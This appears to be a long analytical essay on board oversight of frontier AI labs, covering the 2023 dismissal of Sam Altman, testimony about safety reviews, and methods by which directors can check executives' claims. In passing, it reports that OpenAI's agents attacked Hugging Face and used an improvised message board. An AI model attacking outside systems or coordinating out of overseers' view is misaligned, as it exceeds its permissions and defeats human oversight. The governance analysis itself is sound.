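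McCauley's testimony also covered potential conflicts of interest that Altman had not disclosed. Altman confirmed at the trial that he holds an indirect interest in OpenAI through the start-up investor Y Combinator, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* reported that Musk's lawyers also raised OpenAI's dealings with companies in which Altman has a stake, such as the chip maker Cerebras and the fusion company Helion. None of this proves that a deal was improper.

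Toner said in an interview that the directors took so long to act because Altman always had an innocent-sounding explanation. Any one of those explanations might have been true. Like NASA's reviewers, the directors depended on information from the people they were overseeing.

### What the directors heard about safety reviews

In the same interview, Toner said that Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's few formal safety processes. She said this made it practically impossible for directors to know how well those processes worked. This is a more serious complaint for a board trying to judge safety culture than the silence about ChatGPT, because directors who believe a false answer are less likely to ask questions than directors who know they have been told nothing.

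The Deployment Safety Board, a joint body through which OpenAI and its main investor, Microsoft, reviewed new models before release, came up more than any other process at the trial. Murati testified that Altman told her OpenAI's lawyers had decided that one new model did not need to go through this review. Futurism's *Under Oath* reports that Altman's statement was incorrect. Murati had checked with Jason Kwon, a senior company lawyer. When a lawyer asked her whether Altman had been telling the truth, she said "No".

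Musk's lawyer Steven Molo went further than Murati and contended that Altman had released the model, GPT-4 Turbo, without a safety review. Molo put this claim to David Schizer, a nonprofit expert whom Musk's side was paying $1,500 an hour. Schizer said a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). His opinion depended on Molo's account, and Murati's evidence establishes only the false statement. Sutskever, who described the episode in a memo to the directors, admitted in an October 2025 deposition that he did not know whether the model had gone through the review or whether Altman had wanted it to.

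Even a completed review would have provided limited evidence of safety. Toner testified that nobody had a clear-cut way to test a model and that the safety board's methods had become "somewhat less slapdash" over time.

### The test in India

Late in 2022, Microsoft tested an unreleased OpenAI model on users in India before the Deployment Safety Board had finished its review. McCauley learned of it when an employee took her aside as she left a board meeting and asked whether she knew about "the breach" in India. Altman had briefed the directors for hours without mentioning it. This account comes from a New Yorker investigation that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes at length in *OpenAI #16*.

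Accounts differ on which model it was. The New Yorker called it an early version of ChatGPT, while Mowshowitz describes it as an early version of GPT-4. Campbell testified that it was GPT-4, running in Microsoft's search engine Bing, according to *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. The Indian news outlet Madhyamam reports that Microsoft first denied using GPT-4 in the tests and later confirmed it. Microsoft told Semafor in 2023 that it had begun testing a chat feature in India in late 2020 with "earlier models", but it could have switched to GPT-4 two years later. GPT-4 is the better-supported answer, because a company is unlikely to withdraw a convenient denial unless it was wrong.

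They also differ on who was at fault. According to Madhyamam, OpenAI had reportedly advised against the test and Microsoft went ahead without clearance. That would make Microsoft mainly responsible for the release, though not for what OpenAI's directors heard afterwards. Madhyamam adds that nobody told OpenAI's leaders about the test at the time. If so, the employees who advised against it either did not know it had gone ahead or did not tell their superiors.

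The New Yorker's wording implies that Altman knew about the test and left it out of his briefing. If he did, the omission is evidence about his candour. If he did not, an employee outside the boardroom knew more than the chief executive about a missed safety review, which suggests that the company was poor at passing on bad news. Jacob Hilton, an OpenAI researcher at the time, said people had more or less ignored the incident. His remark is better evidence of safety culture than which model was involved, because it describes how the company reacted when someone skipped a required check.

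### Two executives and a 52-page memo

By the autumn of 2023, the outside directors knew of several worrying incidents and had an explanation for each. They had little evidence from inside management until Sutskever and Murati provided some.

Sutskever said in his deposition that for at least a year he had considered replacing Altman. He waited until several directors had left in quick succession and Altman's allies no longer had an obvious majority on the board. He discussed Altman's management with the three outside directors, and one of them, probably D'Angelo, asked whether he had screenshots. He then wrote them a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying", of undermining his executives and of setting them against one another. He sent it as a disappearing email and did not show it to Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to end the discussions.

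Murati told the directors about similar behaviour. Toner testified that what the two executives told them had substantially advanced the board's own concerns. McCauley said the directors were hearing about a "toxic culture" in which other people copied Altman's dishonesty. That is a direct claim about OpenAI's internal culture, but the directors' main informants were senior executives, who could describe the executive team much better than they could describe an ordinary engineering group.

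The directors also had fewer independent sources than they seemed to have. Most or all of the screenshots in Sutskever's memo came from Murati. He relied on her claims about why Altman had left Y Combinator and why Brockman had left the payments company Stripe, without checking them. He also did not ask Kwon about the safety review. He said he believed what Murati told him and had not thought to speak to the people the memo named.

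Suppose, using invented figures, that an executive is three times as likely to give a damaging account of a dishonest chief executive as of an honest one. A director who starts out 50% confident that the chief executive is dishonest should be 75% confident after one such account and 90% confident after two independent ones. If the second executive is mostly repeating the first, the director should stay close to 75%.

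Both informants had grievances against Altman. One complaint in the memo was that he had told Sutskever and another research leader, Jakub Pachocki, conflicting things about how the company would be run. Two days after the dismissal, Microsoft's technology chief, Kevin Scott, told colleagues that Sutskever had been "increasingly at odds" with Altman, in a message reproduced in Internal Tech Emails' *The fate of civilization is at stake* (2026). Murati testified that Altman had undermined her in her job.

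An accusation can be true even if the accuser has a grievance, because the executives who are misled most often by a dishonest chief executive will usually have the best evidence and the strongest reasons to resent him. Screenshots help because directors can read the original words, but Murati had chosen which ones to pass on. The memo suggested other people the directors could question, but Sutskever did not know whether the directors had questioned them. He said he had since learned that second-hand knowledge is "an invitation for further investigation".

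The directors' fear of Altman made such an investigation difficult. If they had interviewed ten more people, each with a 5% chance of alerting him, the chance of at least one leak would have been about 40%. The four directors signed the decision to dismiss him on 16 November.

### What the directors misjudged

The directors were wrong about how the company would respond. Sutskever testified that he had not expected employees to feel strongly either way. The board made Murati interim chief executive. She had complained about how Altman managed her, but she wanted him to keep his job and pressed the directors to justify his removal more fully.

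On the Saturday after the dismissal, the directors talked briefly with Anthropic about a merger that would have put Anthropic's leaders in charge of OpenAI. Sutskever opposed the idea. He recalled that the other directors were more supportive, Toner most of all, but that practical obstacles ended the talks.

OpenAI's executives told the board that the company would be destroyed if Altman did not return. Sutskever recalled Toner replying that its destruction would be consistent with the mission. Her answer was defensible as a statement of principle, because a charity that exists to make AI benefit humanity need not preserve a company in all circumstances. It was also likely to alarm people whose jobs depended on the company. In text messages from the trial, collected in Internal Tech Emails' *Directionally very bad*, Murati told Altman on Sunday evening that the directors "don't care if everyone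 quits".

By then Murati was working to bring Altman back. The directors had explained their reasons for firing Altman to her and had decided to replace her with Emmett Shear, a former head of the video site Twitch. The public and most employees still had no examples of Altman's conduct. Publishing some might have won the board more support, but the best examples came from Murati's messages and would have exposed her as a source.

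McCauley testified that directors also heard that Altman and Brockman were calling employees to tell them about "an evil coup". The board had not prepared a competing explanation that employees could check.

### What the staff letter measured

Late on Sunday 19 November, Altman texted Murati to suggest that employees sign a petition saying they would all quit and join his new venture. Microsoft would employ them. Early on Monday, Murati asked Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, to confirm that all OpenAI staff could have jobs there at the same pay, and he did. The organisers removed this assurance from the public letter and passed it on privately.

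Murati told Scott that morning that the letter had nearly 500 signatures, including Sutskever's. According to 中国企业家杂志, she was the first to sign. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually threatened to leave unless the board resigned and brought Altman back, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026). On 21 November the two sides agreed that Altman would return under a new board chaired by the software executive Bret Taylor, with D'Angelo and former Treasury secretary Larry Summers as the other members.

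Employees could sign the letter for reasons other than confidence in Altman, though many people read it as a vote of confidence in him. Campbell, who worked on AI safety, testified that she signed because she feared employees would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she thought would care even less about safety. She believed Altman's return was the best way to stop OpenAI from disintegrating. After he came back, she worried that the new directors lacked their predecessors' experience with safety.

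Other signatories had reservations too. Murati had complained to the directors about Altman, and she testified that OpenAI had been at "catastrophic risk of falling apart". Sutskever, who had told Altman he was dismissed, said in his deposition that he definitely did not think, at that point, that the company's destruction would serve its mission.

Nobody knows how many of the 700 thought as Campbell did. The number can't be inferred from the letter, because people who admired Altman and people who only wanted the company to survive both had reason to sign it. About 91% of employees signed, but a small change in the unknown share of non-supporters who signed would greatly change the estimate of his support. Suppose 98% of his supporters signed. If 80% of the other employees also signed, about 61% of staff approved of him. If 90% of the others signed, only about 11% of staff approved of him.

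Signing the letter was also fairly safe. Microsoft had promised equal pay, hundreds of colleagues were signing, and anyone who didn't sign might have been noticed if Altman returned. The letter did show that nearly everyone was prepared to threaten to leave, and that threat was enough to defeat the board.

### The WilmerHale review

In December 2023, a special committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the dismissal. The firm examined more than 30,000 documents and conducted dozens of interviews, including with former directors and executives. It considered the complaints that had reached the old board and some other issues it identified itself. In March 2024, OpenAI announced the result and published the committee's six-paragraph summary, but not a full report.

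According to the summary, WilmerHale found that the dismissal followed a breakdown of trust between Altman and the directors. It also found that the old board's public statement accurately described its reasons and that the board acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". The directors moved quickly, without warning important stakeholders, making full inquiries or giving Altman a chance to respond. They expected the dismissal to ease management problems and did not foresee that it would destabilise the company. The new board expressed full confidence in Altman and returned him to the board.

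The criticism of the old board's procedure is convincing because Sutskever, later testifying under oath, called the process rushed and blamed the directors' inexperience.

The summary is less helpful on whether the directors were right to distrust Altman. Fortune (2024) observed that the announcement did not explain what had caused the loss of trust. WilmerHale found that Altman's conduct did not require dismissal, which leaves open whether it justified dismissal. WilmerHale also found that the decision to dismiss him did not arise from concerns about OpenAI's statements to investors, customers or business partners. That finding does not cover the directors' complaint, which was about what Altman had told the board.

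WilmerHale found that the decision to dismiss Altman did not arise from concerns about "product safety or security". This finding and the testimony about India and GPT-4 Turbo can both be true. The directors could have thought the products safe enough and still dismissed Altman because they could not trust what he told them about safety reviews. The finding therefore does not show that the dispute had nothing to do with safety culture.

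Mowshowitz thinks the review was mostly for show and designed to acquit Altman of possible crimes. He relies on the New Yorker, which found that some employees were shocked by how little OpenAI disclosed. Altman told the magazine he believed every director who joined after his return had received an oral briefing on the findings. A person with direct knowledge called this a lie. Some directors said doubts about the review might require another investigation. A commenter in the online discussion *An OA update* passed on a claim that the investigators were not offering witnesses confidentiality. If this was true, employees who still worked for Altman had good reason to be guarded, but a second-hand report from an unnamed source deserves little weight.

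"For show" is too strong a description of the review, because WilmerHale read 30,000 documents and endorsed the old board's account of its own motives. In his deposition, Sutskever said he had no reason to doubt the independence of Taylor or Summers, though he could not vouch for the investigation. But the new directors owed their seats to the agreement that had restored Altman, and dismissing him again might have brought back the crisis. They had a strong incentive to keep him unless the findings were extreme, so their stated confidence in him is weak evidence about what WilmerHale found.

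The review led OpenAI to strengthen its conflict-of-interest policy and set up an anonymous hotline for employees and contractors. Both changes addressed weaknesses that the former directors had described.

### What other boards can learn

OpenAI's directors learned about ChatGPT from social media, about what had happened in India from an employee after a meeting, and about Altman's treatment of executives from two people who were unhappy with him. This was because their regular source of information was Altman, whose candour they were trying to judge, not because they were lazy or incurious. Other boards that rely mainly on a chief executive for information about a lab have the same weakness, even if the chief executive is entirely honest, because they have no good way to verify that.

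The case also shows that a board's legal power to dismiss a chief executive can be hard to use. A lab's value depends heavily on researchers whom competitors want to hire, so directors need reasons that staff will accept and some idea of what the lab's largest partner will do. Secrecy can protect a board's sources until the vote, but afterwards it prevents the board from explaining its decision.

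Some features of the situation were peculiar to OpenAI in 2023. A nonprofit board that did not answer to shareholders controlled a very valuable company, and four directors could fire Sam Altman. McCauley testified that the structure was meant to resist pressure from investors but depended on the company's leaders keeping the board informed. OpenAI was also small enough for Microsoft to offer everyone a job over a weekend. Its workforce is now several times larger, which would make such an offer harder to repeat.

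No comparable testimony has emerged about what executives at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI told their directors about AI safety. At Meta and SpaceX, the chief executive has exceptional voting power, so a board revolt would probably fail even if the staff did not oppose it. Google DeepMind's chief executive answers to Alphabet's, who could replace him without a vote of Alphabet's board. Anthropic is the closest parallel to OpenAI, because its founders and employees hold enough votes to overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust. If directors chosen by the Trust turned against the chief executive, his supporters might be able to use those votes to defend him, whereas OpenAI's employees had to threaten to resign.

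## How directors can check what they are told

In 2023, OpenAI's directors could hardly check Sutskever's memo, because any unusual conversation with staff might have alerted Altman. A director who talks to employees every quarter can check such claims more easily, because one more conversation won't seem unusual. A new director should therefore start using each of the channels below in her first few months, while nothing seems wrong.

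Delaware law already lets a director inspect a company's books and records for a purpose reasonably related to her position, and OpenAI's agreement with California gives the Foundation access to the Group's employees. She should also ask the chair to confirm in writing that directors may speak to any employee without a manager present, read original documents as well as summaries, and hire advisers at the company's expense. These terms are easier to negotiate before there is a problem to investigate.

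### Meetings without management

A director should ask for time without executives at the end of every board meeting, and for private conversations a few times a year with the heads of safety, security and legal. The New York Stock Exchange requires the non-management directors of its listed companies to meet regularly without executives. At Anthropic, Reed Hastings is the natural person to lead these meetings, because The Standard names him as the lead independent director.

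When directors meet without the chief executive, they may raise doubts they had held back. They can also learn of disagreements among executives by speaking with them privately. A good question for a head of safety is what she removed from her last board presentation and who asked her to.

Directors who have all read the same board papers may be able to compare only their impressions of those papers. A head of safety may stay guarded if the chief executive sets her pay. If the directors meet alone only during a crisis, calling such a meeting will warn everyone that something is wrong.

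### Conversations with staff below the executives

The director should get a full staff list and choose people from it at random to interview. She should ask each of them about events, such as the last time a launch date moved because of a safety finding, or what happened to the last person who objected to a release. She should not keep notes that would identify the people she interviews.

Who picks the names matters a great deal. Suppose 10% of a lab's staff would describe a serious problem if a director asked them. The chance that a set of interviews misses the problem is:

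chance of missing it = (1 − share of staff who would describe it)^(number of interviews)

If 10% of staff would describe a problem, the chance that a director misses it after talking to 15 randomly chosen people is 0.90^15, or about 21%. If management picks the 15 from teams where only 2% would describe it, the chance rises to 0.98^15, or about 74%. Management may do this without meaning to hide anything, simply by offering the director its most impressive teams.

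If the director began at even odds that the problem existed, hearing nothing in the random interviews should lower her estimate to about 17%. Hearing nothing from management's choices should lower it only to about 42%. (Both figures assume that nobody reports a problem that does not exist.)

Fifteen random interviews are about as informative at a lab with 5,000 employees as at one with 500. To bring the chance of missing the problem below 5%, the director would need 29 random interviews, or 149 if management chose the interviewees. The 29 random interviews would take about 22 hours at 45 minutes each, and several directors could share them.

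Even a random sample is less reliable if staff are afraid to speak. If 10% of staff know about a problem but half of them decide not to mention it, a director who interviews 15 people has a 46% chance of not hearing about it. Managers can also undermine the interviews by coaching people, sitting in, or asking afterwards what the director wanted to know.

Random interviews across the company are also likely to miss a problem confined to one team. Suppose a lab has 5,300 people, and half of one 50-person team would describe a serious problem but nobody else would. Fifteen random interviews across the company would miss it about 93% of the time, but five within the team would miss it less than 3% of the time. The director should therefore add a few interviews in the teams where a failure would do most harm, such as those that run hacking evaluations or respond to alarms.

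### Visits

On a visit, the director should ask to sit in on meetings that would have happened without her, such as a launch review or the handover between two on-call teams. She would learn much more there than from a tour and demonstrations, because she could see who speaks, whether anyone contradicts a senior person, and how the group treats an ambiguous result.

People behave better when someone is watching, so it helps if a director chooses which meeting to observe from the team's calendar at short notice, and comes back several times. Much of a lab's work also happens in written messages. She could ask to read the complete discussion of one recent alarm, since the team can't rehearse a conversation that has already taken place.

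### Exit interviews and survey comments

The director should ask for the notes of exit interviews with everyone who left a safety or security team, and with a random sample of other leavers. She should call some of them about six months after they leave. By then they need a good reference less, though they may still own shares. The company should confirm in writing that no confidentiality agreement prevents them from speaking to a director.

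Conversations with former employees can reveal why they left and whether they had raised the same complaint while they worked there. Exit interview notes alone are weaker evidence, because the human resources department writes them.

A director reviewing a staff survey needs the response rate, the results by team and the written comments, because a summary of the main themes can omit a rare but serious complaint. Suppose employees write 2,000 comments, and 60 of them (3%) describe pressure to shorten safety tests. A summary that ranks topics by frequency may leave this out because many more comments are about pay and workload. If the director reads 200 comments chosen at random, she can expect about six to mention the pressure.

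Raw comments can reveal who wrote them, so an outside firm should remove identifying details before directors read them. The firm should keep the originals in case someone questions what it removed.

### Records of overruled objections

A director should ask for a list of every occasion in the past year when someone responsible for safety or security recommended delay, further testing or a restriction, and a manager overruled them. Each entry should give the date, the recommendation, the manager's reason and what happened afterwards. Some of the managers' decisions will have been sound, since safety staff can be too cautious. The director should look more closely if the same manager keeps giving the same reason.

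Managers can keep the list short by persuading people to withdraw objections before anyone records them, or by calling an objection a discussion. Employees may also stop writing objections down if they expect to lose. An empty list at a lab that releases models every few months should make the director suspicious. To test the list, she can pick one launch, read the messages from the two weeks before it, and check whether every serious objection in them is on the list.

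Under version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, dated July 2026, Anthropic publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. Employees comment on the draft, and their comments go to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust along with the final report.

The board usually receives these after the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy, have approved the report. The board and the Trust must approve it themselves only if Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the danger from other companies' models. At least 200 employees see the unredacted report, so a director can ask a few of them whether the comments she received include the most serious ones they heard.

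### Quarterly reports under SB 53

California's SB 53 has required large frontier developers to run an anonymous internal reporting process since January 2026. According to the bill's official digest, the process covers the same dangers and breaches as the law's protection against retaliation, but an employee needs only a good-faith belief to use it, a lower standard than reasonable cause.

Every month, the company must tell the person who made the report how its investigation is going. It must also share the reports and its responses with officers and directors every quarter, except any accused in the report. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) describes these quarterly disclosures as summaries. A director should request the reports themselves, with identifying details removed, and ask the board's lawyer whether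 the statute allows management to send only a summary. Directors can then read an engineer's own words, which have not passed through the four handovers described earlier.

The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that only a select group of employees can use the process. The danger they report must also be catastrophic, so an engineer who noticed agents using an improvised message board in May 2026 might not have thought what they saw qualified. If a quarterly report is empty, the director should ask how many employees the process covers and how many of them know they are covered.

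Quarterly reports are also slow. A concern raised at a random time waits an average of six and a half weeks for the next report, whereas OpenAI's agents began their main attack on Hugging Face two weeks after the alarm of 27 June. The board should ask to be told of urgent concerns within a day or two and use the quarterly reports to look for patterns.

Directors of parent companies should check which board receives the reports. At OpenAI, the developer is presumably the Group, so Kolter should see the reports through his right to the Group board's papers. If a lab is a subsidiary, its directors may all be employees of its parent. If Congress replaces SB 53 through the pending FRONTIER Act, a board would have to ask management to continue the reports voluntarily.

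### Breach reports to Anthropic's board

Anthropic has promised its directors similar reports about breaches of its scaling policy. Any employee can report a possible breach, anonymously or by name, to the Responsible Scaling Officer or to at least one executive who does not work for that officer. Anthropic has committed to investigate, document its findings and update the board every quarter on all reports, including those it could not substantiate. It must notify the board promptly if it substantiates a report that involves a material safety risk.

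Unsubstantiated reports are valuable to directors because managers usually decide whether a report is substantiated. A director can read the reports that managers rejected and ask who investigated each one, how long the investigation took and whether the person who made the report accepted the result.

The scaling policy requires that at least one board member be able to receive complaints about the Responsible Scaling Officer. A new director should find out who that is, since two of the seven directors run the company. The policy has no similar provision for complaints about the chief executive, who approves the risk reports jointly with the officer, so the director should also ask who would receive those complaints.

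The process's main weakness is that it covers only breaches of the policy. A decision can comply with every rule and still be reckless, especially now that Anthropic has dropped its promise to pause unilaterally. The company also commissions an outside review of its procedural compliance about once a year. Reviewers can confirm that a required assessment took place, but not that it was done well.

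Anthropic's first published list of lapses is an example of what directors might receive. Anthropic announced the four lapses, all from the policy's first year, in October 2024 and records them in its history of the policy (Anthropic, 2026). In one, it finished a round of evaluations three days after a three-month deadline. In another, some evaluations lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. Anthropic judged that none of the lapses had posed more than minimal risk.

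Publishing such small failures is modest evidence of candour. But in three of the four cases, Anthropic's remedy included changing the policy. For the late evaluations, it extended the deadline to six months, arguing that rushing makes evaluations worse. That argument is reasonable, but a series of reasonable changes can still gradually lower a company's standards. Anthropic's board has to approve every amendment, so directors can ask each time whether the new wording would excuse something that has already happened.

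### People who work for the board

The board could employ one or two people to arrange the random interviews, read survey comments and compare management's papers with the original records. A full-time analyst who works 2,000 hours a year has as much time as eight directors who each give 250 hours. The board could also retain a lawyer and a technical adviser who do no other work for the company.

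The board must hire these people, set their pay and have the sole power to dismiss them, because otherwise they will have a reason to please the executives they are checking. They can also lose their independence if they hope for a job at the lab, or if every request for data goes through the chief executive's office. The director should ask them every quarter which requests management refused or delayed.

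### How internal audit works

Internal audit is a more established way for a board to check a company. Internal auditors work inside the company, test whether managers' controls work, and report to the board, usually through its audit committee. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) explains that the head of internal audit tells directors how far they can trust the figures the chief risk officer gives them on the size of the company's risks.

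Schuett, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, found no public sign that any frontier developer had an internal audit unit. Large listed companies such as Alphabet and Meta normally have internal auditors, but the profession has traditionally concentrated on finance. A director at either company should ask whether this year's audit plan includes the AI lab.

Signatories of the EU's code of practice must decide who is responsible for assuring the board that the company manages its most serious risks properly. They can give this role to internal audit, but they don't have to. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes how a lab could do so.

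The head of internal audit ranks the company's risks and lists the controls meant to contain them. She then proposes a plan of reviews for the coming year, which the board approves. In each review, her team examines whether a control is well designed and whether people follow it. The auditors report their findings to managers and the board, including the name of the person responsible for fixing each problem, and later check that the fixes were made.

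In an invented example by Gomez and colleagues, auditors carry out three reviews, spending 100 days on tests of a model's hacking ability, 100 on the filters that block harmful answers and 80 on the response to incidents. For the third review, they read the instructions, incident logs and results of practice exercises, and interview the response team. If OpenAI had run a review like this in early 2026, it would have had a fair chance of finding that the rules on who could stop an evaluation were unclear.

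### What internal auditors may inspect

Internal auditors should, by professional standards, have unrestricted access to the records, systems and people they need. A frontier lab has good reason to hesitate before granting this, because someone who stole a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) could run it without safeguards. Gomez and colleagues sort the evidence into four types.

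| Type of evidence | Examples | What it can establish | Security risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | Organisation charts, board minutes, policies | Who is supposed to decide | Low |
| Procedural | Internal procedures, system documentation | Whether a control is well designed | Moderate |
| Operational | Interviews, incident records, internal messages | Whether people follow the control in practice | Medium to high |
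| Technical | System logs, test results, model weights | Whether technical safeguards work | Highest |

Operational evidence is the most useful for judging culture because it can show that a team has found ways around a rule. Auditors can usually get it without access to the model weights, so a lab cannot reasonably cite the risk of theft to forbid interviews. For technical evidence, a lab can give auditors limited time in a sealed computer environment and log everything they open.

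Auditors who do not get enough evidence should offer only "limited assurance" and explain what was missing, so directors should look for that phrase. An auditor who has read only policies might truthfully report that governance is sound. Something similar happened at the credit agency Equifax, which had risk registers and written incident procedures but left known weaknesses unrepaired. Attackers exploited them in 2017.

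### Internal audit and outside evaluation

Outside evaluators such as METR mostly test particular models or safeguards. Internal auditors can examine the whole organisation, including models that the lab uses only internally, and can check six months later whether a repair has lasted. OpenAI kept its staff's decisions out of the questions it agreed with METR and Redwood Research, but a board could order its own auditors to find out who advised continuing on 27 June and why.

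Outsiders are more credible to the public, which seldom sees internal audit reports. Gomez and colleagues observe that people may think a purely internal team is judging its own work. They favour a permanent head of audit inside the company who brings in outside specialists for particular reviews. Employees can then keep the most sensitive material, while the specialists supply skills the internal team lacks.

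A lab can start internal audit without first building a large department. The British bank Monzo relied entirely on an outside firm for internal audit in 2018 and had brought most of the work in-house by 2024. Outsourcing is quick, but an AI lab would have to show the outside firm a lot of secret material, and the firm might also be trying to sell the lab consulting services.

### The costs and limits of internal audit

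The main drawback is the time reviews take. The three in the example add up to 280 days, more than a year's work for one auditor, not counting the hours engineers spend answering questions. Companies normally audit high-risk areas once a year, which may not be often enough for a lab whose models and teams change within months. Auditing everything each quarter would take safety staff away from their work. Gomez and colleagues suggest annual reviews of governance, more frequent ones where risks change fastest, and reviews lasting six to eight weeks when something unexpected happens.

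Audits can delay releases too. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before releasing GPT-4, and Schuett thinks internal auditors would plausibly have found flaws in some of its methods, which could have added weeks or months. Such a delay may be justified, depending on the flaws. A board that sets up internal audit should decide in advance which findings would delay a launch, or executives will argue about it shortly before the launch.

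Senior managers can also weaken the auditors' independence informally. They may influence the head of audit's pay, suggest leaving a sensitive subject until next year, or offer her a better job. An auditor who used to work on a safety team may be reluctant to criticise controls she helped to design. The director should meet the head of audit alone at least twice a year, and ask what management wanted removed from the audit plan and which fixes are overdue.

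Good auditors for this work are scarce because few people understand both auditing and frontier AI. Schuett recommends training some auditors in AI and some AI specialists in auditing. Studies in other industries associate internal audit with stronger controls and better fraud prevention, but this may be because well-run companies are more willing to pay for good auditors. There is no comparable evidence from a frontier lab.

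Schuett is also cautious about whether internal audit would have changed events at OpenAI in 2023. An audit could not have repaired the directors' relationship with Altman, but an auditor could have asked Kwon whether the legal department had exempted GPT-4 Turbo from a safety review, so the board would not have had to depend on Murati's account.

### Trust, responsibility and staff disputes

Executives have reasonable objections to directors talking to their staff. A chief executive who feels watched may tell the board less, as Adams and Ferreira's model predicts. Managers may also lose authority. If a director remarks to an engineer that a test looks thin, the engineer may take it as an instruction to repeat the test, making it unclear who is responsible for the launch date.

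Most of this damage comes from secrecy and from directors giving orders. The director should tell the chief executive that she interviews staff every quarter and explain how she chooses them, without revealing what any individual said. In the interviews she should ask questions, and she should not give instructions or share opinions about pending decisions. If she learns something that needs action, she should take it to the chair or the relevant committee, who can ask the responsible executive for an answer. The interviews may still reduce trust somewhat, but OpenAI's experience in 2023 suggests that relying on the chief executive alone is riskier.

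Employees may also try to use a director in their own disputes. Someone who has lost a promotion can describe a rival's project as unsafe, and may sincerely believe it. OpenAI's directors received most of their written evidence from one executive with a grievance. A director should investigate a complaint like this, but look for a document or an independent witness before repeating it. She should also ask who disagrees and why.

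A director must not promise an employee complete secrecy, because her duty to the company may oblige her to pass on a report of danger or lawbreaking. She should say at the start that she will protect the employee's name as far as she can. A private talk with a director may not carry legal protection, so if the employee wants to make a formal complaint, the director should explain how to make one that does.

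Boards elsewhere have made contact with staff a normal part of their work. The UK's corporate governance code asks listed companies to appoint a director from the workforce, set up a staff advisory panel or give one outside director responsibility for hearing from employees. Companies that do none of these must explain what they do instead. In Germany, employee representatives hold half the seats on the supervisory boards of companies with more than 2,000 staff. They give the board direct knowledge of the workplace, though they have their own interests in matters such as pay and jobs.

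Giving one outside director the responsibility would be the easiest of these arrangements for an AI lab to copy. Staff would know whom to approach, and executives would know that her conversations were part of her job. The other directors should still hold some interviews themselves, or the board would again depend on one person's summary.

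## What a director's praise, criticism or silence is worth

A director who has interviewed staff and read the original records knows far more about a lab than she is free to publish. Outsiders hear from her only occasionally, perhaps in a statement when she joins, an interview or a resignation letter. To judge what her words are worth, they need to ask what she would have said if she had thought better or worse of the lab.

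### Why directors say so little

A director's duty of loyalty requires her to keep the company's secrets and board discussions confidential, usually even after she leaves. It also forbids her from harming the organisation merely to clear her own name. A director of the OpenAI Foundation has more freedom to speak publicly than most, because the Foundation exists to serve a mission and a public warning might advance that mission. But under the usual norms of nonprofit boards, she would first raise her concern with the other directors and the chief executive, and go public only if that failed.

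A director also has legal reasons to be cautious. OpenAI received a subpoena after the Hugging Face breach, and an investigator could quote a director's careless remark. Anthropic's directors must now follow the disclosure rules for listed companies, so they can't give a journalist or an investor important news that isn't public.

A director may also stay quiet to keep her influence. Toner says Altman tried to push her off OpenAI's board after she co-wrote a policy paper that criticised the company. A director who expects similar treatment will criticise her company publicly only over something very serious, if at all.

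The table gives invented figures for how directors might behave over a year. The observer initially thinks a director is equally likely to be satisfied with her lab or seriously worried about it.

| What she does in public | Satisfied directors | Worried directors | Likelihood ratio | Chance that she is worried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Praises the lab | 30% | 20% | 0.67 | 40% |
| Says nothing of substance | 69.5% | 75% | 1.08 | 52% |
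| Criticises the lab | 0.5% | 5% | 10 | 91% |

Silence is almost worthless as evidence here because most worried directors keep quiet too. If 60% of them felt free to criticise and only 20% stayed silent, silence would lower the chance that a silent director was worried to about 22%. Praise is weak evidence because a worried director may still want to calm the staff or keep the chief executive's trust. Criticism is strong evidence because the same constraints make it rare. The last column is only about whether the director is worried. She may be worried and wrong, or satisfied because nobody has told her about the problem.

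### Christiano's statement on joining the board

When Paul Christiano joined the OpenAI Foundation's board on 9 September 2026, he wrote that his joining was "not an endorsement or criticism of OpenAI's safety practices in particular". He thought the world should judge OpenAI and all other AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

This was good advice, because a careful lab might appoint a well-known safety researcher for his judgement, but a careless lab might also appoint him for his reputation. The OpenAI Foundation's announcement described Christiano as an independent voice on whether the industry's safeguards are adequate, so the foundation gained some credibility from him before he had attended a meeting. Outsiders could also overestimate his power. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* reported that he was joining the boards of both the company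 and the nonprofit, although he has no vote on the company's. The appointment also weakened outside oversight, since Christiano must now stay out of all model evaluations in his government job, including those of OpenAI's competitors.

His statement did include some praise, saying he was encouraged that the rest of the SSC, the board and OpenAI's leaders were taking the risks seriously. But he named no decision that showed this, and a new director would be unlikely to say publicly that his colleagues weren't taking the risks seriously.

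His warning that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to make the risk acceptable deserves more weight, because few people publish such a warning about an organisation they are joining. But it is still mainly evidence of what he thinks about AI, since he judged the whole industry the same way and cited nothing he had seen inside OpenAI. Some press coverage presented his view of the industry as a complaint about one company, as in Raj's headline, *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*, though that article quoted his disclaimer in full.

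### The argument about his independence

Some AI safety researchers thought the appointment would stop Christiano from speaking candidly. One critic, who had also been affiliated with OpenAI, wrote that such ties had led safety researchers, including Christiano and the critic, to behave with low integrity. The critic interpreted Christiano's new role as a commitment not to discuss honestly what the leading AI companies were doing, and left a research community that Christiano's ideas had shaped.

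Others thought it reasonable for some people to join powerful institutions and speak less freely in public while the rest stay independent. One person who considered technical work at OpenAI unethical still defended the board role, and trusted Christiano to leave and explain why if he came to think it was doing no good.

The participants also disagreed about his tone. Several understood that he had written more gently than he would have as an outsider, and one suggested that readers should imagine the harsher version. Another replied that the statement was still stark by the standard of his earlier writing. Outsiders can't know how much he held back, so a reader who tries to correct for it may invent a criticism he never intended.

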